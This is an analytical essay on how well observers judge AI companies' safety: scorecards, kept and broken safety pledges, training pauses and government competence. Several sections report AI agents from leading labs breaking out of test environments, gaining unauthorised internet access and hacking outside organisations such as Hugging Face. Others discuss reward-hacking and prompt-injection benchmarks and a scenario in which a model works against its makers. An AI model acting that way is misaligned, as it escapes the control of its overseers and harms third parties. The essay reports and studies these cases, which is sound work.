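Comparing editions is another rough check. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, all within 0.1 of their scores the following summer. Because the panel stayed largely the same, this is better evidence that the reviewers were consistent over time than that other reviewers would agree with them.

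OpenAI's overall grade still fell from a C+ to a C, because 2.3 appears to be the lowest score that earns a C+. The institute's summer report is inconsistent about this small change, giving OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

Scores lower in the ranking moved more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but their scores had been only 0.07 apart in December. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition, 1.02 in December and 0.47 the next summer. Reviewers probably had so little evidence about DeepSeek that small changes in what they read, or in how they treated missing information, had a large effect on its score. Its safety practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much within a year.

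An average can also hide a change that reviewers thought important. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between December and July, although the company had withdrawn a pledge to pause, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Do the scorecards agree with each other?

The two scorecards have five companies in common. The institute ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta comes third and Google DeepMind fourth. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, then:

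rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Two random orders of five companies would agree at least this closely only about one time in 24. But with so few companies, a small change in one score can alter the result a great deal. If Google DeepMind had scored five percentage points lower on SaferAI's scale, it would have dropped behind xAI and the correlation would have been 0.7.

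The scorecards are also not independent of each other. The institute took both the indicators and the evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. The institute's ranking of the five companies stays the same without that domain, so the shared indicators cannot be the only reason the scorecards agree. But both groups read many of the same company documents, and a misleading document could mislead both.

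Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking depends on how SaferAI weights its criteria. Meta did better on identifying risks (23% against 22%), analysing them (27% against 21%) and governance (15% against 11%), while Google DeepMind did better on treating risks (27% against 20%). Equal weights put Meta ahead by one point. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead with 21.6% to Meta's 21.0%. Similarly, giving 40% to risk identification would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic into first place.

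AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. It covers companies' safety work more broadly, including the research they publish, while SaferAI counts only written commitments. Meta had described in detail how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and how the company would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework contained more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

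Companies' rankings also varied widely between categories in AI Lab Watch. In a copy from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, the highest of the seven companies, and gave OpenAI and xAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, OpenAI scored 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%.

Stelling and colleagues say the scorecards complement each other because they measure different things. That is a fair defence of SaferAI's method, but it weakens the argument that agreement between scorecards confirms either of them. If they measure different things, a correlation of 0.9 could arise simply because companies with large safety teams also write longer policies.

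### Do the scores measure documents or conduct?

SaferAI warns that its scores may be wrong in either direction. A company with strong internal practices but sparse documents will score too low, and one that makes detailed promises and breaks them will score too high. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also mainly checks whether a process exists on paper, so a company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it has set the threshold too high to catch anything.

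A company can lose points by misunderstanding a question. In 2023 Anthropic was marked down for how it managed training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were grading documents, they were right to mark the answer down, but the score was weak evidence of how Anthropic handled its training data.

The Future of Life Institute's indicators go beyond written policy to include performance on safety benchmarks, harmful incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Meta, for example, had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but lost credit because it actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

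Disclosure seems to affect the scores a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey and took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would have been 1 in 126. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that the scores are flawed. But answering is itself one of the indicators, and it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack.

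xAI's fall is consistent with this. It failed to answer for the first time, and its grades for governance and information sharing each dropped by at least a full letter. Its grade for current harms was already an F and could not fall further.

A company that cooperates with one scorecard may not cooperate with another. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks developers to report on their own openness, and the share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024, but the index's staff had to write the first draft of its 2025 report. A company that doesn't report may therefore be short of staff time or have a low opinion of the scorecard.

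### Open models

Mistral, a French company that came last in the summer 2026 index, objected that the method suited only closed models, while many of the models Mistral publishes are open-weight. It argued that businesses using open-weight models decide how to deploy them and can build safety controls to fit their own needs, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered the survey.

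Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once people have the model on their own computers. The same problem affected Meta's score in the 2023 review, where the company lost points on model security and misuse monitoring.

But the objection cannot explain most of Mistral's low score. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models, and all three scored higher. Even if Mistral deserved a C for current harms, the same as Google DeepMind, instead of an F, raising one of six domains by two points would add at most 0.33 to its average. That would give Mistral 0.66, roughly level with xAI. Mistral also received an F for governance and for having no published safety framework, and a company can write a framework whether or not its models are open.

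A lower grade for open models may still be fair. If the businesses that download a model can skip the safety controls, some of them will. The grade could then be a reasonable measure of the risk Mistral's models create, even if it is a poor measure of the company's competence.

### Chinese regulation

Comparing Chinese and Western companies raises a similar problem. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow laws, official standards and draft rules. Some of the standards are voluntary in name, but regulators use them to decide whether a company has complied with binding law. Penalties can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service and prison. To help reviewers judge Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute added a summary of these rules to the evidence for each domain.

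The summary left open how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. The institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment, not the companies' own leadership on safety. It said that deferring entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. It gave all three companies the same three recommendations, word for word, which suggests it had little to say about them individually.

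There is a reasonable case for discounting legal compliance. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks from the most advanced AI, so a company that only obeys the law may do nothing about them. Conduct that the law requires is also weak evidence of a company's intentions, because the company might not have chosen it freely.

If so, reviewers should apply the same discount to Western companies. The institute itself notes that five of them published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A reviewer who credits Meta for publishing a framework under legal pressure but discounts Z.ai's compliance with Chinese rules is attributing Meta's conduct to its character and Z.ai's to its circumstances.

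Whether a safety score should count safeguards that rules require depends on what the score is for. A buyer who wants to know whether a model is likely to cause harm should count every effective safeguard, whoever required it. Someone trying to predict what a company would do without the rules should count only what it does beyond them, so a single grade cannot serve both purposes.

### The incidents of summer 2026

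The index covered evidence up to 3 June. Between July and September, the public learned that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-known case was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. All four AI companies ranked in the index's top four.

If such incidents had struck four of the nine companies at random, the chance of hitting exactly the top four would again be 1 in 126. Three other differences between the companies offer a better explanation for this pattern than the safety scores do, although at face value a high score looks like a warning sign.

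The first is capability. An agent has to be good at hacking to get into a protected system, and the leading American models are considerably better at it than most others. A careless developer with a weak model may have no incidents.

Companies also differ in how much they test. In the OpenAI case, the agents broke out of a test environment, and a company that runs more tests of hacking ability gives its agents more chances to do so. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape, and another runs 500 tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, the first developer would have two escapes and the second would have 0.5, even though an escape is five times less likely in each of the first developer's tests.

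Finally, outsiders usually learn only about incidents that somebody discloses. In an earlier example, a careful developer had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one had a 10% chance, so an accident was strong evidence of carelessness. Suppose the careful developer reports every accident and the careless one reports one in ten. Each year, 2% of careful developers and 1% of careless ones will then report an accident. If the two kinds are equally common, a developer that reports an accident is twice as likely to be careful as careless. Incidents that the victim notices are better evidence, because the developer cannot keep them quiet.

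The index's design makes this problem worse. Companies earn credit for testing dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, so the public is most likely to hear about accidents at the companies with the highest scores. The incidents therefore don't show that the ranking should be reversed, but they don't support it either, because nobody has a comparable count for the other five companies.

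They do count against anyone who took a high rank to mean that a company had its models under control, which the institute never claimed. Its Existential Safety domain, which includes how well companies monitor and control the models they use internally, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. OpenAI had also told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. These comments were more informative than the overall ranking, although they did not predict what happened that summer. A month after the index came out, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advised businesses to treat the grades as a guide to how a supplier is run, not as a certificate that its models behave safely.

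A fairer test would have one outside body monitor every company and compare how often agents of similar ability enter systems they should not, per thousand hours of use. If companies with better grades had fewer incidents, the grades would contain useful information about safety. No outsider currently has the data to make this comparison.

### Scoring the models instead

Some newer scorecards test the models themselves and don't use company documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker at the end of 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole to score well without completing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini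 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Another benchmark measures how easily an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Two of Google DeepMind's larger models did best, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan had developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, so the partnership does not seem to have led to a flattering result.

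Google DeepMind's overall grade of C does not show this contrast. The contrast may partly come from differences between Google's models, since the fast, cheap Gemini Flash did badly on one test and the larger models did well on the other. A business choosing a model needs to know which model each result refers to, and a company-wide grade cannot provide that.

Tests of models have their own validity problem, because each measures only one kind of behaviour. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The article refers to recent incidents in which models pursued their goals so persistently that they caused harm. A model that refuses every harmful request can still cause harm in this way during a harmless task, so a good score on the index would not show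 that the model is safe to use as an agent. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a first step.

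## How well did observers predict whether AI companies would keep their safety promises?

Outsiders can test their judgement of a company's intentions by later checking whether it kept its promises. From 2023 on, some observers expected AI companies to keep their safety promises even to their own disadvantage, while others expected companies to break them under competitive pressure. Few on either side wrote down a probability and a date, so only a handful of predictions can be checked.

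### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Its evidence comes from documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

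The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple did worst, with four (13.3%). Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7% cannot average more than 21%.

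These scores don't measure how often companies kept their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling them. The July version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any then available, so companies that never built such a model arguably had no commitments to keep.

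Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. If each said yes about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so 75.6% is only moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models, but none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. This suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises that also serve their business, though the study could not show what they would have done without the pledge.

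At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. They said they would publish safety frameworks, and would not develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds in those frameworks. By early 2026 twelve companies had published frameworks. SaferAI gave such frameworks low scores, which suggests that publishing one was the easy part of the promise. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

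### Predictions about a pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committing to pause training or delay release if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The following month, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that good policies of this kind were a necessary first step toward pausing AI development. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would make Anthropic pause.

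Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought the security requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted, so they would never stop it from building larger models. He set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market's odds of a pause were near zero, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

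Habryka's forecast has done better. Anthropic brought in its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and kept developing more powerful models. But the market was supposed to resolve against Hubinger only once Anthropic reached the next safety level, ASL-4. The company has since removed the ASL-4 standards from its policy, so it is unclear how anyone could now settle the bet.

Anthropic itself hoped in 2023 that other developers would copy the policy, that its danger thresholds would help people agree about the risks, and that governments would help with the most demanding safeguards by the time it needed them. Anthropic (2026) judged that the first hope had largely come true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and governments in California, New York and Europe later required safety frameworks. The other two hopes mostly failed. Observers who expected the policy to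 spread were right, as were those who doubted that it would make Anthropic stop.

Some sceptics claim more foresight than they can document. After Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he had never had any faith in it. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand. Yudkowsky also told people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up. That rule favours cynics, because a company can break an open-ended promise at any time, however long it has kept it.

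### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The commitment had always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

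Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections already in place. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

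Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. The old policy had also given Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

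Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on which employee an observer asked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he conceded that people could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. If so, two careful outsiders who talked to different employees could have made opposite forecasts, and both would have been mistaken to treat one employee's view as the company's intention.

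Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by July. Williams and Freund had warned by March that other developers might use Anthropic's change as an excuse. That was a good forecast of what the others would do, but Anthropic cannot have caused all of it, because OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

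### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety a few weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

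On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsements required little of the laboratories, but OpenAI soon had to act. On 20 September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

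OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

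Anthropic decided on 30 November to delay training its next model, though there had been no new incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better models. Later that day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

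The table sets out how each event bears on the two views that observers held before 2026.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence that companies accept costs for safety | Evidence that competition wins |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pause pledge | It announced the change openly | It cited competition as a reason |
| By July: three rivals weaken or drop theirs | None | Four leading developers had now retreated |
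| August and September: OpenAI pauses training | It gave up weeks of some training | It resumed quickly, and outsiders had not checked all its fixes |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It withheld a planned product | Outside testers were scoring GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of the year |
| November: Anthropic delays training | No new incident forced it to | It was free to choose a delay it could afford |

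Neither side predicted this sequence of events well. Sceptics were right that the written pledges would not last, but some inferred that companies would not slow down at all. In April Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected Anthropic to do nothing for safety that would interfere much with its business plans. He promised to admit he had been wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

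It is debatable whether the November delay proved Mowshowitz wrong, because he had not defined "extended" or "importantly costly". Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

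### Pausing before and after an accident

A company that pauses after a public accident may be doing so to protect its reputation. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety for its own sake or only for its reputation. After an accident, the first kind of company would pause 95% of the time. The second would pause 80% of the time, because customers and prosecutors are watching. A pause then raises the probability that the company cares about safety for its own sake from 50% to only 54%. Without an accident, if the first kind would pause 30% of the time and the second 5%, a pause raises the probability to 86%.

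Failing to pause after an accident would have been much more informative than pausing. In this example, it lowers the probability that the company cares about safety from 50% to 20%. OpenAI's pauses are therefore evidence against the most cynical view, that it would carry on regardless, but they do little to show which of the less cynical views is right.

OpenAI's September pause also differed from the kind the old pledges promised, because the company stopped training to repair a known fault and resumed when it believed it had fixed it. A pause under Anthropic's original policy could have lasted much longer, since the company would have had to invent new safeguards while its rivals kept working. An observer could reasonably expect a developer to stop for repairs and still doubt that it would accept an open-ended pause.

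OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face hack, and another incident would have been very damaging.

Anthropic's delay comes closest to a preemptive pause. Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. But it followed a summer of incidents, and more than 1,000 people had signed a statement about the company's risks less than two weeks earlier. The same delay in spring 2026, when Anthropic had just dropped its pledge and faced less public pressure, would have revealed more about its intentions.

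### Were the leaders insincere?

One explanation for why companies abandoned their pledges is dispositional: their leaders never meant to keep them. Another is situational: the leaders were sincere, but pressure from rivals and investors made their promises hard to keep. A mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn shows how the second could happen. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI. The first firm to succeed gains a great deal, but a catastrophe would harm every firm, including any that had dropped out. As more firms join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed.

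In this model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of AGI is negative. A simplified example (not from the paper) shows why. Two firms each value winning at 8 and a catastrophe at −100. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if one firm races and 12% if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 0 | −10 |
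| Firm races | −2 | −8 |

Neither firm wants to race if the other holds back. But a firm that expects its rival to race does better to race too, because it would suffer from any catastrophe anyway and racing gives it a chance of winning. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A firm that was 60% sure of this in 2023 and 40% sure in 2026 would make a pledge and then abandon it, even though its leaders' values had not changed. The same reasoning explains why a credible promise to hold back can slow a rival down, and why a leader who sincerely fears AI might build it while calling for regulation.

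The model shows that competition could make sincere leaders break a pledge, but not that it did so here. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so competition alone does not explain why it made a promise it would later find too burdensome to keep. Its leaders may have been insincere, or they may have been poor forecasters who expected more help from governments than they got, which is largely Anthropic's own account. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka arguing that Anthropic's employees gained goodwill from the impression that the policy was binding. That gives them a motive for insincerity, but a sincere company would have gained the same goodwill.

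Competition can also push towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks soon after Anthropic. The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors do not always punish caution either, although they may have been responding to something else that day.

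The best evidence of whether the leaders were sincere would be internal records from 2023. If executives privately expected to drop the pledge as soon as it became expensive, they were insincere. If they had planned how a pause would work and what it would cost, they probably meant it. Lawsuits and whistleblowers sometimes make such records public.

Promises that barely affect a company's competitive position could also help distinguish between the two explanations. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of safety staff, or require its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would set it back much against its rivals, so a company that refused such commitments could not easily blame competition.

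Outsiders can also test the situational explanation by watching how companies respond when competitive pressure changes. If it is right, companies will make stronger promises when their rivals do. Amodei's proposals for binding rules on the whole industry and Altman's similar comments fit this, but public anger was rising at the same time and could also explain them. Anthropic's 14-day wait may provide a clearer test. Competition would be the likely reason if the company gave up the wait just after a rival released a better model, while its leaders' priorities would be easier to blame if nobody was threatening its lead.

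### The companies in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario that they presented as their best guess about the next few years. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which keeps its strongest models for its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In October 2027 the public learns from a leak that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they carry on, which leads to human extinction, and in the other they slow down.

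The scenario is hard to score as a forecast of company conduct because it has two endings, and either decision fits one of them. Its detail also makes it unlikely to come true in full. If a scenario contains 20 independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1%. A fairer test is whether companies have behaved broadly like OpenBrain.

Events have matched the scenario in some ways. Leading developers kept building more capable models after seeing signs that they could not fully control them, and outsiders helped expose some incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down voluntarily, more than a year before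 the scenario's leaders have to choose whether to do so. Several real developers are also close together at the front, whereas the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, has a comfortable lead over its American competitors.

In February 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the decision that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would come after about 46 months, in early 2029. The grading dealt mainly with technical progress and money, so it provides little evidence about whether the authors understood how companies behave.

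Critics complained that the scenario's other actors are unrealistically passive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Events in 2026 partly support him. Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents, independent researchers investigated it, and California sued. But none of them faced an AI as capable as the one in the scenario, so Buterin's criticism has not been tested under the hardest conditions.

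Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks real companies are still doing far too little. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. By that standard, a six-week delay is weak evidence that companies will choose the scenario's safer ending.

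## Are regulators judged accurately?

The evidence is too thin to say whether observers generally overrate or underrate AI regulators. People who follow AI disagree sharply about whether governments could write and enforce the rules needed for a slowdown lasting years or a treaty with China. Some consider officials hopeless, and others suspect that the most powerful ones are much more capable than they look. Some observers may also rate an organisation lower merely because it is in the public sector. Experiments suggest that this prejudice depends on who is judging and whether the organisation has just failed.

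### Hopeless governments

Ihor Kendiukhov's LessWrong post *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) criticizes stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) for nearly always giving the AI a fairly capable opponent. An AI must be brilliant to outwit competent people, so readers may conclude that they are safe until such an AI exists. Kendiukhov thinks a system only slightly more capable than people could cause a catastrophe if institutions ignored obvious warnings. He imagines a minister telling a lab to turn off its safety filters because they hurt the country's competitiveness, or officials playing down the first deaths.

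His real examples are embarrassing. OpenAI made a programming error that reversed a model's rewards. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages.

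But all of these examples come from companies. Like the famous intelligence failures, they are also a skewed sample, because people rarely write about training runs that go smoothly. The ban on Nvidia's modified chips is better evidence about a government, since American officials took about ten months to impose it after recognising the problem. That delay could reflect incompetence, but it could also reflect lobbying or careful legal drafting.

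One reader of the post objected that incompetence might also limit the danger. The reader argued that AI research depends on chip factories, clean data and reliable software, and that incompetence might ruin these before anyone built a system that could kill everybody. Another reader hoped that a near miss would make organisations more careful. Others pointed out that some existing scenarios already assume incompetence, and that Daniel Kokotajlo does not regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent.

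Another commenter pointed out that a key disagreement in the wider debate about AI safety is whether institutions will use safety techniques well. Optimists often argue that a particular technique could keep advanced AI under control. Pessimists may agree, but expect the people in charge to use it badly or not at all. Two experts can therefore agree about the technology and still give very different odds of disaster.

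### Hidden masters

The opposite view has circulated online as the "hypercompetence theory of government". *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more cautious version of the argument. It describes intelligence agencies as a mixture of weak parts that outsiders can easily see and strong parts that they cannot, so people who have met ordinary officials wrongly assume the whole agency is like them.

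Staff turnover is one reason this could happen. Suppose half of an agency's staff work in badly run offices, where 30% leave each year, and the other half work in well-run offices, where 5% leave. Then 86% of the people who leave will come from the badly run offices. An outsider who relies on former employees will hear mostly about those offices and systematically underestimate the agency's competence, even if every former employee is honest.

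Some historical cases support the idea that governments have hidden skill. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before American academics published them. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. The Soviet Union also hid its huge biological weapons programme.

The post also says agencies can keep secrets partly because their employees assume that anyone offering to buy information is probably a colleague testing their loyalty, so they refuse. This suspicion doesn't deter employees who approach a buyer they know is genuine. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, did this when he approached the Soviet embassy in 1985. He sold secrets for nearly nine years and lived far beyond his salary before the FBI arrested him.

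Critics of the stronger theory cite the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Both were top priorities for the United States, yet commanders sent their superiors inflated reports about the Afghan army, which collapsed in 2021. Defenders reply that a capable inner group would not intervene in every part of the military, because doing so would expose it. They also suggest that looking like a dull bureaucrat is a good way to avoid notice.

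These replies protect the theory by making it hard to test. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency has a highly capable core. If an agency without such a core would bungle a major operation 60% of the time, and an agency with one would do so 50% of the time, a bungled operation lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 45%. Failure is then weak evidence against the theory, and neither failure nor a lack of visible success can be evidence for it. The post concedes that there is little good data.

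Historians could run a fairer test by comparing declassified programmes, chosen without regard to how impressive they were, with what outside experts believed at the time. Even if the intelligence agencies did well, that would be weak evidence of skill among the people who write and enforce AI safety rules, who usually work elsewhere in government.

### Does a public label lower an organisation's marks?

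Real public and private organisations do different work with different budgets, so comparing opinions of them cannot separate prejudice from reactions to those differences. To avoid this problem, Hvidman and Andersen (2016), in *Perceptions of Public and Private Performance*, described the same hospital to Danish students as either public or private. Students rated the public hospital as less productive, but they did not rate its treatment of patients any lower. The researchers had considered Denmark an unlikely place to find prejudice against public services because it has a large welfare state.

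Later papers differ on whether the Danish students marked the public hospital down for effectiveness. *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs* (Johnson, Meier and An, 2019) reports that they marked it down for effectiveness, efficiency and red tape, and rated it slightly higher for benevolence. *Disentangling the perceived performance effects of publicness and bureaucratic structure* (van den Bekerom and van der Voet, 2021) lists a penalty only for efficiency and red tape.

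Johnson and colleagues repeated the experiment twice in the United States, once with adults recruited online and once with students. Participants read about Atlas Hospital, which had 450 employees, modern equipment and well-trained staff. A county owned it in one version and a company in the other. Participants rated the two versions about equally on effectiveness, efficiency, red tape and benevolence.

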